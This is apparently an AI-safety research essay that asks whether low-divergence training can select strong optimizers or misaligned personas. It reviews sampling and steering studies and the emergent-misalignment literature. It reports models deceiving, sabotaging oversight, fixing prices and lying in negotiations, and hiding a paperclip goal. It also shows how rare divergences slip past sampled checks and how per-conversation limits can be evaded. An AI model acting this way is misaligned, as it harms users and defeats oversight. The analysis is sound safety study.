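Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by sharpening the base model's distribution over whole texts. If the base model gives a text probability p, they aim to sample it with probability proportional to p^α, where α is greater than 1. This differs from lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose opening A leads to a single text with probability 40%, and opening B leads to three texts with probability 20% each. With α = 2, sharpening over whole texts gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight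 of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. Sharpening each token separately gives the openings weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so B is more likely, even though each of its texts is less likely than A's.

Nobody can compute p^α for every possible text, so Karan and Du use an approximate method:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it.
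3. The program compares the two versions' probabilities under the base model and keeps the new one with a chance that depends on the ratio.
4. After several rounds, the model moves on to the next block.

The method needs no training, examples or checker. Karan and Du report that it nearly matches reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and beats it on a set of programming tasks. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the conclusion with a faster method. It also found that sharpening improves a model after reinforcement learning, but by less, which fits the idea that the training had already done some of the sharpening. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced another version that is 7 to 40 times faster and at least as accurate in 13 of 16 comparisons.

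The results were much less favourable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied Karan and Du's sharpening method to Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. On MATH-500, sharpening raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, accuracy was 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with sharpening and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. On the 2025 contest, sharpening did better than ordinary sampling, but no better than always taking the most likely token. Sharpening also made long answers less reliable, raising the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12.2% to 22.4%.

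Whether sharpening "matches" reinforcement learning thus depends on the base model, the problems and how well the trained model does. Sharpening recovers solutions that already have fairly high probability under the base model. When the right solution is less likely than several wrong ones, sharpening pushes the model towards the wrong ones.

A sharpened model can also lie far from the base model. Multiplying p by p^(α−1) is equivalent to KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the text's own log-probability as the reward and β = 1/(α−1). At α = 4, the setting Zhang, Lu and their co-authors used, a choice between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% becomes 84% and 16%, which adds 0.13 nats of divergence. A text with 100 such independent choices would add 13 nats. This reward favors typical text, so sharpening works against the unusual means that define a strong optimizer.

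### How few words reinforcement learning changes

Another way to look for the solver is to compare a base model with its trained version one token at a time. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, did this for Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it with reinforcement learning. They computed the base and trained models' next-token predictions at every position in the trained models' answers, then measured how much the predictions differed using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

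The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, the more constrained of the two training methods. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO, which has no penalty on divergence and produced a much stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, changed far more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly promoted words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So", while supervised training promoted many kinds of words, including irrelevant ones.

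The trained models rarely wrote anything that was very unlikely under the base model. Where the two models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. For DAPO, only about 5% of these first choices had a probability below 1% under the base model.

Meng, Huang and their co-authors then had the base model answer AIME problems, but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence was high. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers.

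| Exam and training method | Trained model's tokens put into the base model's answers | Accuracy | Base model's tokens put into the trained model's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
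| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Each exam has only 30 problems, although the researchers sampled 32 answers to each. The pattern also held for other models and datasets they tried. Accuracy rose steadily as they allowed more swaps, with no sudden jump after which the base model solved the problem by itself.

If training selects an agent from a mixture, divergence should be highest at the start. In the chess example, the divergence faded once the moves had identified the engine, because the base model then predicted that the engine would keep playing. In the mathematics experiments, divergence was also highest at the start of an answer, and it rose a little at the end. But individual answers also had large differences scattered throughout, and the base model needed help at many of those points.

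Zhang, Lu and their co-authors measured how much of the gain comes from an answer's opening words. Their trained model almost always begins with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model opens in many ways. They compared several ways of writing answers to 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| How the answer is written | Accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|
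| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, plus the base model's likeliest token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Same opening, plus the trained model's likeliest token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Forcing the first word provided 35% of the gain. Like a prompt, a forced first word adds divergence only once. If the base model opens one answer in 1,000 with "Alright", forcing that word adds 6.9 nats in total, however long the answer is. Of the mathematics experiments, this comes closest to selecting a better solver with one low-divergence choice, but the solver it selects is only slightly better.

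"Alright" may work because of where the base model saw it. Zhang, Lu and their co-authors cite research that found such openings in the models' training data. If the data includes answers by earlier reasoning models, the solver that "Alright" brings out would imitate another AI system. The premise that people wrote the training text would then be weaker for recent base models than for older ones.

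The rest of the gain required the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions, or about 250 choices per answer, since the resulting answers averaged 6,217 tokens. The trained model also had to read along at every step to decide when to intervene. Improving with this much help doesn't show that the base model is a strong problem solver on its own.

Repeated attempts provide better evidence that the base model has some of the ability itself. It solved 30% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 40% for the trained model. If the base model solves a problem once in 16 tries, training needs a divergence of only log(16), or 2.8 nats, to make success certain. When the trained model made the choices at points where the two models disagreed, the base model solved 67.5% of the problems in at least one of 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So reinforcement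 learning makes some solutions more reliable and others harder to reach.

### Steering the base model from inside

Researchers can also change the base model's internal state while it writes, instead of borrowing tokens. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in reasoning models' answers into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards writing that kind of sentence when added to its internal state. Both models then read the same text as the answer is written. Where they agree on the next token, the program writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's internal state determines which vector to apply, and the base model writes the token.

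For four models trained with reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. For the largest, which had 32 billion parameters, steering raised the base model's accuracy on school-level word problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the reasoning model. The program steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

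The method recovered only 11% of the gap for four models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model's answers. Venhoff and his co-authors conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the 11% result could also reflect limits in how they trained the vectors.

Experiments on two of the models checked whether the vectors mattered by replacing parts of the procedure. Random vectors made accuracy worse than the base model's. The right vectors at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model and none for the smaller one. Choosing the kind of reasoning at random recovered 20% to 28% of the gap. The base model can therefore carry out the steps, but much of the skill lies in choosing them, which the reasoning model did in this experiment.

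*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives a reason for caution about what the base model can do. It reports a direction, extracted from the base model's internal state, that is linked to backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model didn't. So a base model can represent something that training later uses, without using it for the same purpose itself. Venhoff and his co-authors' vectors may have worked because they were trained specifically to change the base model's output.

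Very light training can have large effects too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single vector at one layer of a model at a time. At many layers, this recovered a substantial fraction of the gain from training every weight. At the last layer, the vector mostly made the model open its answers with words such as "To" or "Step". Simply starting the answer with those words improved accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of that vector's gain. Venhoff and colleagues report that other researchers recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance with rank-1 adapters, which restrict the change in each weight matrix to a single pattern. They also cite a group that found marked improvement after training on a single well-chosen example.

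Changing very few parameters can still change the output a lot. A single vector acts at every token, so if it added an average of 0.1 nats each time, the total divergence over a 1,000-token answer would be 100 nats. These results suggest that the ability was mostly in place before the training, but they don't show that the trained model's divergence from the base model stayed small.

### How many nats did the gains take?

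The main results of these experiments are counts of tokens, swaps or steered positions, not measurements in nats. Meng, Huang and their co-authors report the capped Jensen–Shannon divergence at each token, but no total KL divergence for an answer. Their figures still allow rough estimates.

Improving accuracy can take little divergence. Applying the event bound to right and wrong answers shows that going from 8.2% to 44% correct takes at least 0.46 nats per answer on average. The smaller improvement in the experiment by Zhang, Lu and their co-authors, from 10.0% to 19.3%, takes at least 0.04 nats. These lower limits hold for any method, but they can be nearly reached only if the base model solves every problem about equally often. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a model that always solves that problem must diverge from it by at least 6.9 nats.

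The real models probably moved much further. KL divergence in either direction is at least twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Meng, Huang and their co-authors elsewhere use a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1 to mark a large difference. If every swap in the AIME 2024 experiment happened above that level, each one added at least 0.2 nats of KL divergence. The total would be at least 7.6 nats for SimpleRL's 38 swaps and at least 56 for DAPO's 280. This estimate is rough, partly because they measured divergence after discarding unlikely tokens. If the trained model was instead certain of each swapped token, and the base model gave it one chance in three, the totals would be 42 and 308 nats.

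The swap counts and percentages imply answers of roughly 1,000 tokens for SimpleRL and 3,600 for DAPO, so all four estimates come to less than 0.1 nats per token. At that rate a trained model looks almost identical to its base, but the stronger model's total divergence appears to be far above a limit of 10 or 20 nats. This doesn't rule out a better solver within that limit, because training without a divergence penalty isn't aimed at finding the closest one.

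### Better solving and harder pursuit

The studies measure chess strength or accuracy on problems with known answers, not how intensely a model pursues a goal. In the AIME experiments, a model could score only by finding the correct answer. It had no answer file to edit, no grader to deceive and no other task to neglect. A model whose accuracy rises from 8% to 44% could therefore be pursuing the goal no more intensely than before. To measure that intensity, a researcher would have to give the base model and the trained model a task with a tempting shortcut that people would normally refuse, and compare how often each takes it.

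Zhang, Lu and their co-authors found that the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model, and that it wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3. The longer answers don't necessarily reflect greater effort, since length can be a habit that training rewarded. Persistence on one mathematics problem also may not carry over to a task in the world. Inserting "Wait" and similar words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices, so the words themselves weren't the source of the gain.

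In chess, the difference between skill and goal pursuit is even clearer. Maia-2 predicts better moves when given a player rating of 2000 instead of 1100, but nothing in the network pursues winning more strongly. A simulated agent with a bad goal could still do more harm if it solves problems well.

The commercial agents of 2026 write software and work on computers for hours, but developers have trained them heavily, and some teams use no penalty on divergence from the base model. The agents' strength is therefore not evidence of what a small change can bring out, unless the developer also publishes the total divergence over tasks of that length.

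## Can a small change select a persona with different goals?

Researchers have shown many times that a small change can give a language model a different character, usually by making a polite assistant nasty. Far fewer experiments have tested whether the new character has its own goals and pursues them through a long task.

### The assistant as one character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, claim that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot's behaviour depends largely on the Assistant's traits. They acknowledge that the idea goes back to Andreas, janus and others, and they use it to predict the effects of training. They predict that training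 on a question and its answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each character the Assistant might be, given examples of its behavior. Suppose the Assistant is a careful programmer with probability 98.9%, a careless one with probability 1% and a malicious one with probability 0.1%. Suppose the careful programmer writes code with a security hole 2% of the time, the careless one 50% and the malicious one 90%. After five examples of code with security holes, the malicious programmer has 65% of the probability and the careless one has nearly all the rest. After 20 examples, the malicious programmer has more than 99.9%. By the mixture bound, making the malicious programmer certain adds at most 6.9 nats of divergence, as it did for the chess engine.

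Several results fit this account. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no German replies, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

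Studies of models' internal states support the claim that later training reuses characters learned earlier. Chen and colleagues (2025) computed "persona vectors" for character traits. The vector for "evil" is the difference between a model's internal state when instructed to be evil and its state when instructed to be kind. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a vector produces the trait, and that fine-tuning, instructions and examples in a conversation can all move a model along it. The "evil" vector breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to pretraining text on those subjects. Lu and colleagues found an internal direction that tracks how much a model writes as an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base versions of those models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

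*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found something similar for emotions. Simple classifiers detected emotional content from the internal states of base models as accurately as from those of their instruction-trained versions. All of this evidence concerns manner and mood, and a character can be insulting and manipulative without planning beyond its next sentence. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate the share that carries over.

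The account doesn't include an estimate of any character's weight in a base model, so we can't use it to calculate how many nats a particular change of character takes. It also doesn't establish whether the network has any agency outside the characters it writes.

### A secret goal of making paperclips

The same essay describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 wrote as an AI with a hidden goal. The researchers asked the model what made it different from other AI assistants. They began its reasoning, the text it writes before replying, with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned that it could hide the goal by talking about AI systems in general, and then gave an ordinary, harmless answer.

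An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded this goal. They think the network represents the Assistant as an AI, so it produced a secret goal that was likely given the AI characters in its pretraining text.

This looks much more like a stock character than an agent pursuing a goal. The opening words had already established that there was a goal to keep hidden, so the model only had to name one, and a well-read author would choose paperclips. The character did plan to conceal the goal, which is slightly strategic, but it took no step towards making a paperclip. A better test would give the same character tools and a long, unrelated task, then check whether it diverted effort to paperclips when it could.

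Like any prompt, the forced opening adds many nats of divergence from the ordinary assistant but none from the same assistant given the same opening.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The strongest evidence that a narrow change can alter a model's whole character comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained as an assistant, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for eradicating humanity.

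Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's group had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did a model trained on requests that explicitly asked for insecure code, although the answers in its training data were essentially the same. In the persona account, an unrequested security hole is evidence of a malicious or careless author, while a requested one is evidence only of someone following instructions.

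The low rates fit poorly with a literal reading of Bayes' rule. In the example with three programmers, 20 answers made the malicious one nearly certain, but after training on 6,000 real answers, the model still behaved well most of the time. Either the training shifts the weights of characters much less than the rule implies, or it shifts them mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

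Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the standard one, so the effect is not just a loss of learned refusals.

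Reinforcement learning, which is closer to the penalized training discussed in earlier sections, had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. A reward is a single number per answer and contains far less information than a complete example, so they suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. The models' written reasoning supports this, since some of it referred to a "bad boy" persona, to "AntiGPT" or to DAN, a character that internet users had invented to get past ChatGPT's rules.

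The team also compared GPT-4o's internal states before and after fine-tuning, using features extracted from its pretraining data. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was especially effective at controlling the misbehaviour. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

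The effect is less common than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across two random seeds in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They define the effect as a significant gap between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. This test is stricter than counting harmful answers, because any fine-tuning can weaken an assistant's earlier training.

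### How small can the change be?

Much of the case that a small change is enough comes from low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable adjustment to a model and leave its original weights frozen. Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, can produce emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant model with about 14 billion parameters, on risky financial advice.

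They also found that the effect depends partly on superficial features of the data. At first, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed enough to make the model behave again, and later bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again after more bad advice. The OpenAI team found that about 200 benign examples reversed the misalignment, but part of that recovery may also come from the form of the examples.

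A small adapter, like the single vectors that improved mathematics, can change the output a lot. In the rank-1 experiment, a scaling factor multiplied the adapter's contribution by 256. The number of trainable parameters seems to have little effect on how far a character spreads beyond the training subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five assistant models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* and measured unsafe answers on other subjects. After a transformation that stretches out rates close to 0% and 100%, the rates inside and outside the training subject fell close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted all five models. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope changed by at most 0.13, both between the smallest adapters and full fine-tuning and across settings of weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

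The location of the change within the network mattered more. When the researchers updated only the last three layers, the slope for unsafe advice fell below that of full fine-tuning in all ten pairs of subjects, by a median of 0.28. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery of the user, spread at nearly the same rate whichever layers were updated. In a model with three billion parameters, Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) traced much of the effect to a few of the 576 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In a model trained on risky financial advice, resetting the output of five heads to that of the starting assistant cut the misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5%. Resetting five random heads in the same layers left it at 55.3% on average. The rates come from only nine questions, but the gap is large.

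### Why the broad change is easier

A model trained on bad medical advice can learn to misbehave only on medical questions, but Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that misbehaving on all subjects takes a smaller change to the parameters and is more stable. The misbehavior spread to other subjects unless they added a KL penalty on text from those subjects, which kept the model's answers there close to those of the model they started from.

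According to the persona account, a general change of character can use a representation that the network already has, because pretraining text contains many people who are malicious in general and few who are kind and honest about everything except medicine. The narrow version also requires the network to learn to limit the change to medicine. If this is right, a preference for small changes in the weights favours the broad persona, so a smaller change would be a sign of worse behaviour here, not milder behaviour. The KL penalty did help, but only because the developers chose which text to apply it to and had a well-behaved reference model for that text.

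Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), tried to find the narrow solution without a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules and looked for a run that learned the advice better than another run and still behaved better on other questions. The largest such advantage was about two points on a 100-point scale when measured with 320 questions about harm. It was about 17 points with only 24 questions, which suggests that most of that larger gap was noise. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

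The same researchers asked whether fine-tuning had just removed the assistant's training and exposed the base model underneath. They compared the base and misaligned models' scores on the same questions. Scores on the harm questions usually differed significantly, so the fine-tuned model had not just reverted. But the questions that drew worse answers from one model tended to draw worse answers from the other, with an average correlation of about 0.3. Internal states recorded before the fine-tuning, in either the base model or the assistant, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. What a model learned in pretraining therefore seems to affect where the misbehaviour appears, although the training data also matters.

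They also fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but the upvoted ones produced some too. A popular chemistry answer is hardly evidence of a malicious author, so the upvoted result fits poorly with the model adopting a malicious persona. It fits better with fine-tuning eroding the assistant's earlier training, or with a change of style that the judge scored as less aligned.

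### Is it really a change of persona?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning makes a model adopt a general evil persona. They used the model's internal states before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 prompts were from the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil answers of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported the layer with the best correlation in each case, which inflates the average, but they also found the pattern at many other layers. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, such as rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

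They also compared fine-tuning with two ways of making a model evil without changing its weights. One was an instruction to act evil, and the other was eight sample evil answers in the prompt. The table shows averages over four models.

| Method | Average evil score (0–100) | Correlation between distance from the insecure code and evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
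| Instruction to act evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a general change of persona doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. But the average of −0.08 for the evil instruction comes from models ranging from −0.66 to +0.69, so it doesn't clearly show what a general persona looks like. The stronger evidence concerns internal directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

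These results are evidence against the idea that every kind of bad training switches on a single "evil" character. They are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which several characters are available and the prompt determines the weight of each, as it can in a mixture of agents. The weaker version makes less definite predictions, though, and is hard to refute if researchers can propose a different character for every dataset. It would be more convincing if they could predict which character a dataset would select.

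Changing the mix of characters in the pretraining text doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to that text made the finished assistant better behaved. But all four models, each pretrained on a different mix, became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets, and no mix was consistently better than the others. If the new character is modelled on human villains rather than on fictional AI systems, as the responses of the toxic persona feature suggest, then adding well-behaved AI systems to the text would do little to reduce that character's weight.

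### How many nats does the change of character take?

A limit on KL divergence applies to a model's outputs, so it can't be compared with parameter counts or internal directions. The event bound does give the minimum divergence needed to produce a given rate of misaligned answers. On 168 questions outside medicine, the medical model trained by Haseeb and Tahir gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time. If the starting assistant would have given them once in 1,000 answers, the change needs at least 1.3 nats per answer, and if once in a million, at least 3.1. A limit of 10 nats per answer would not rule out a change this large in either case.

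The real divergence is probably higher, since ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to find the closest model that misbehaves at a given rate. Haseeb and Tahir also took pairs of prepared answers to the same question, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how fine-tuning changed the model's preference between them. On their ten validation questions, the average log-probability per token shifted by about 0.29 nats towards the misaligned answer. For two 100-token answers, that would total 29 nats and multiply the odds of the misaligned answer against the aligned one by about four trillion. This isn't a KL divergence, because the answers were fixed in advance and all came from the medical model.

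All of these figures use an assistant as the reference model, so they leave out the divergence from the base model that assistant training produced. Fine-tuning could bring an assistant closer to its base model while making it behave worse, if the bad character was more common before assistant training than after it.

There is little evidence from base models. Schreiber and Goldstein tested some by having them finish sentences, such as one about what the writer would do to someone who betrayed them. Two base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code, but each with only one of two random seeds. The finished assistant DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a larger effect with both seeds. Across their models, those that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment, perhaps because they had more assistant training to lose. We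 would expect a weaker effect in base models if emergent misalignment is partly the loss of an assistant's trained good behavior.

### From harmful answers to goals

A model can recommend robbing a bank without trying to rob one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that splits emergent misalignment into eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. They tested eight open models with 13 harmful datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. None of the eight behaviours requires a model to work towards an outcome over many steps, so a model could score badly on all of them without having a goal.

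Some of the questions in this field do ask about goals, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. The answers describe the character's ambitions, as a villain's lines in a play might, without showing whether the model would act on them. An experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring conduct. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks during training didn't become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Counting villainous answers to general questions would have missed this change, although sabotaging oversight matters more than a nasty remark when an agent has access to tools.

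Instructions provide more direct evidence about goals. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize a business's profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. This looks more like strong optimization than anything in the emergent misalignment experiments, because the model raised its score by means its operators hadn't asked for. But without the same simulation under a milder instruction, we can't tell how much of the conduct came from the wording of the goal. A ruthless trader is also a familiar character in fiction and business journalism, so price-fixing may be what the network predicts such a person would do, rather than the product of a wide search for profitable schemes, though the harm to the other side of the negotiation would be the same.

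Telling the two apart requires measuring effort separately from skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does on a task with how well it should do if it fully used the abilities it shows elsewhere. The tasks include building towers from blocks and estimating heights from repeated measurements. Models ranked in a fairly consistent order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. A motivating prompt raised performance and a demotivating one lowered it, most clearly when a task involved five blocks. Even with the motivating prompt, models performed far below what their abilities would have allowed.

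## Does a limit on outputs bound the planning behind them?

A limit on divergence constrains a model's outputs but not the computation that produces them, because divergence depends only on the probabilities of those outputs.

### Same outputs, different computation

One program can play chess endgames with five pieces or fewer by looking up each move in a precomputed table. Another can play them by searching through possible continuations before every move. If both always play the same best move, the divergence between them is zero, but only the second plans internally, meaning that it represents future outcomes or steps and uses them to choose its present output.

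*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of finding a move. In "direct optimization", a system works out the best response to a situation on the spot, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. In "amortised optimization", a system learns from many solved examples a function that maps situations directly to answers. Learning the function takes a lot of computing, but that computing is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing, whereas one that relies on learned responses needs millions of games to learn from. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the Go program, used a learned network to suggest moves and a search to choose among them.

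According to the post, a direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortized one will probably stay near its past behaviour. Prediction training is amortized optimization, so this tendency may be the best reason to expect a base model to behave mildly. A language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100, for example, would write what people today imagine such a book might say, because that is what its training text contains. The post's argument holds only if the training data itself gives little probability to unsafe outcomes.

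Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* makes a different distinction, between selection and control processes. A selection process tries many options, scores each and outputs the best. One example is simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a candidate solution and mostly keeps the changes that improve it. A control process gets only one attempt, and every step affects the result. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by what its sensors detect and can't go back to try another path. Demski's other examples of control range from thermostats to plants. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without containing an explicit target. A chess program is a controller during the game and uses selection to choose each move.

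A strong optimizer searches, so it uses selection. But an agent that types commands into a computer is a controller, and it could steer effectively towards a bad outcome without comparing alternatives. Demski thinks such a system might be severely misaligned, though not through a treacherous plan it had reasoned out. So showing that a model does no inner search wouldn't show that it is mild.

### The argument that only outputs matter

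A defender of divergence limits can accept all of this and still argue that it makes no difference, because computation affects the world only through a model's outputs. The event bounds also hold however a model produces its outputs, so the limit on the probability of a market crash is the same whether a search or a lookup table chose the trades.

The argument is correct for inputs on which the limit holds and for events known to be rare under the reference, but either condition can fail.

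A limit that a developer has checked on some inputs may not hold on others. The two chess programs match perfectly on smaller positions, but in a position with six pieces the search still works and the table has no entry. For a language model, suppose that an agent behaves exactly like its reference except in one situation in a million, where it diverges by 20 nats. Its average divergence is 0.00002 nats, and a developer who samples 10,000 situations has a 1% chance of seeing the exception. A model that only recalls can also go wrong in a new situation, but a model that plans can go wrong competently, because it can work out a new way to reach its goal.

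The reference may also already contain a planner's choices. When a base model learns from a chess engine's games, it learns moves that a search selected, and it can play them without searching. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, trained its network to imitate the results of its own search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, questions whether this network searches when it runs alone but suggests that it may fail in similar ways. Text can also contain the results of human planning. The published history of a hostile takeover records choices that bankers and lawyers spent months comparing, and a base model that continues such a story can reproduce choices of that kind at zero divergence.

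### Two hundred ordinary orders

A long plan can consist entirely of ordinary steps. Suppose an agent places 200 orders a year for a factory. Suppliers A and B are about equally good each time, and the base model would choose each half the time, independently of its other choices. No single order would look strange.

| What the agent does | Total divergence (nats) | How often the base model would do it |
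|---|---|---|
| Buys from A every time | 139 | One year in about 10⁶⁰ |
| Buys from A 60% of the time | 4.0 | 120 or more orders to A in 0.3% of years |
| Buys from A in 12 particular orders, otherwise like the base model | 8.3 | One year in 4,096 |

If the agent always buys from A, the factory depends entirely on one supplier. At 50 tokens per order, the divergence is only 0.014 nats per token, which looks negligible. But by the event bound, a 10-nat limit on the total divergence allows this outcome in at most 8% of years. The argument from outputs therefore holds here, provided that the developer counts the whole year as one episode. If each order is instead a separate conversation with its own 1-nat limit, all 200 orders stay within their limits even if the agent always buys from A.

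With a slight preference for A, the agent sends A at least 120 orders in about 53% of years, even though no choice becomes more than 1.2 times as likely as before.

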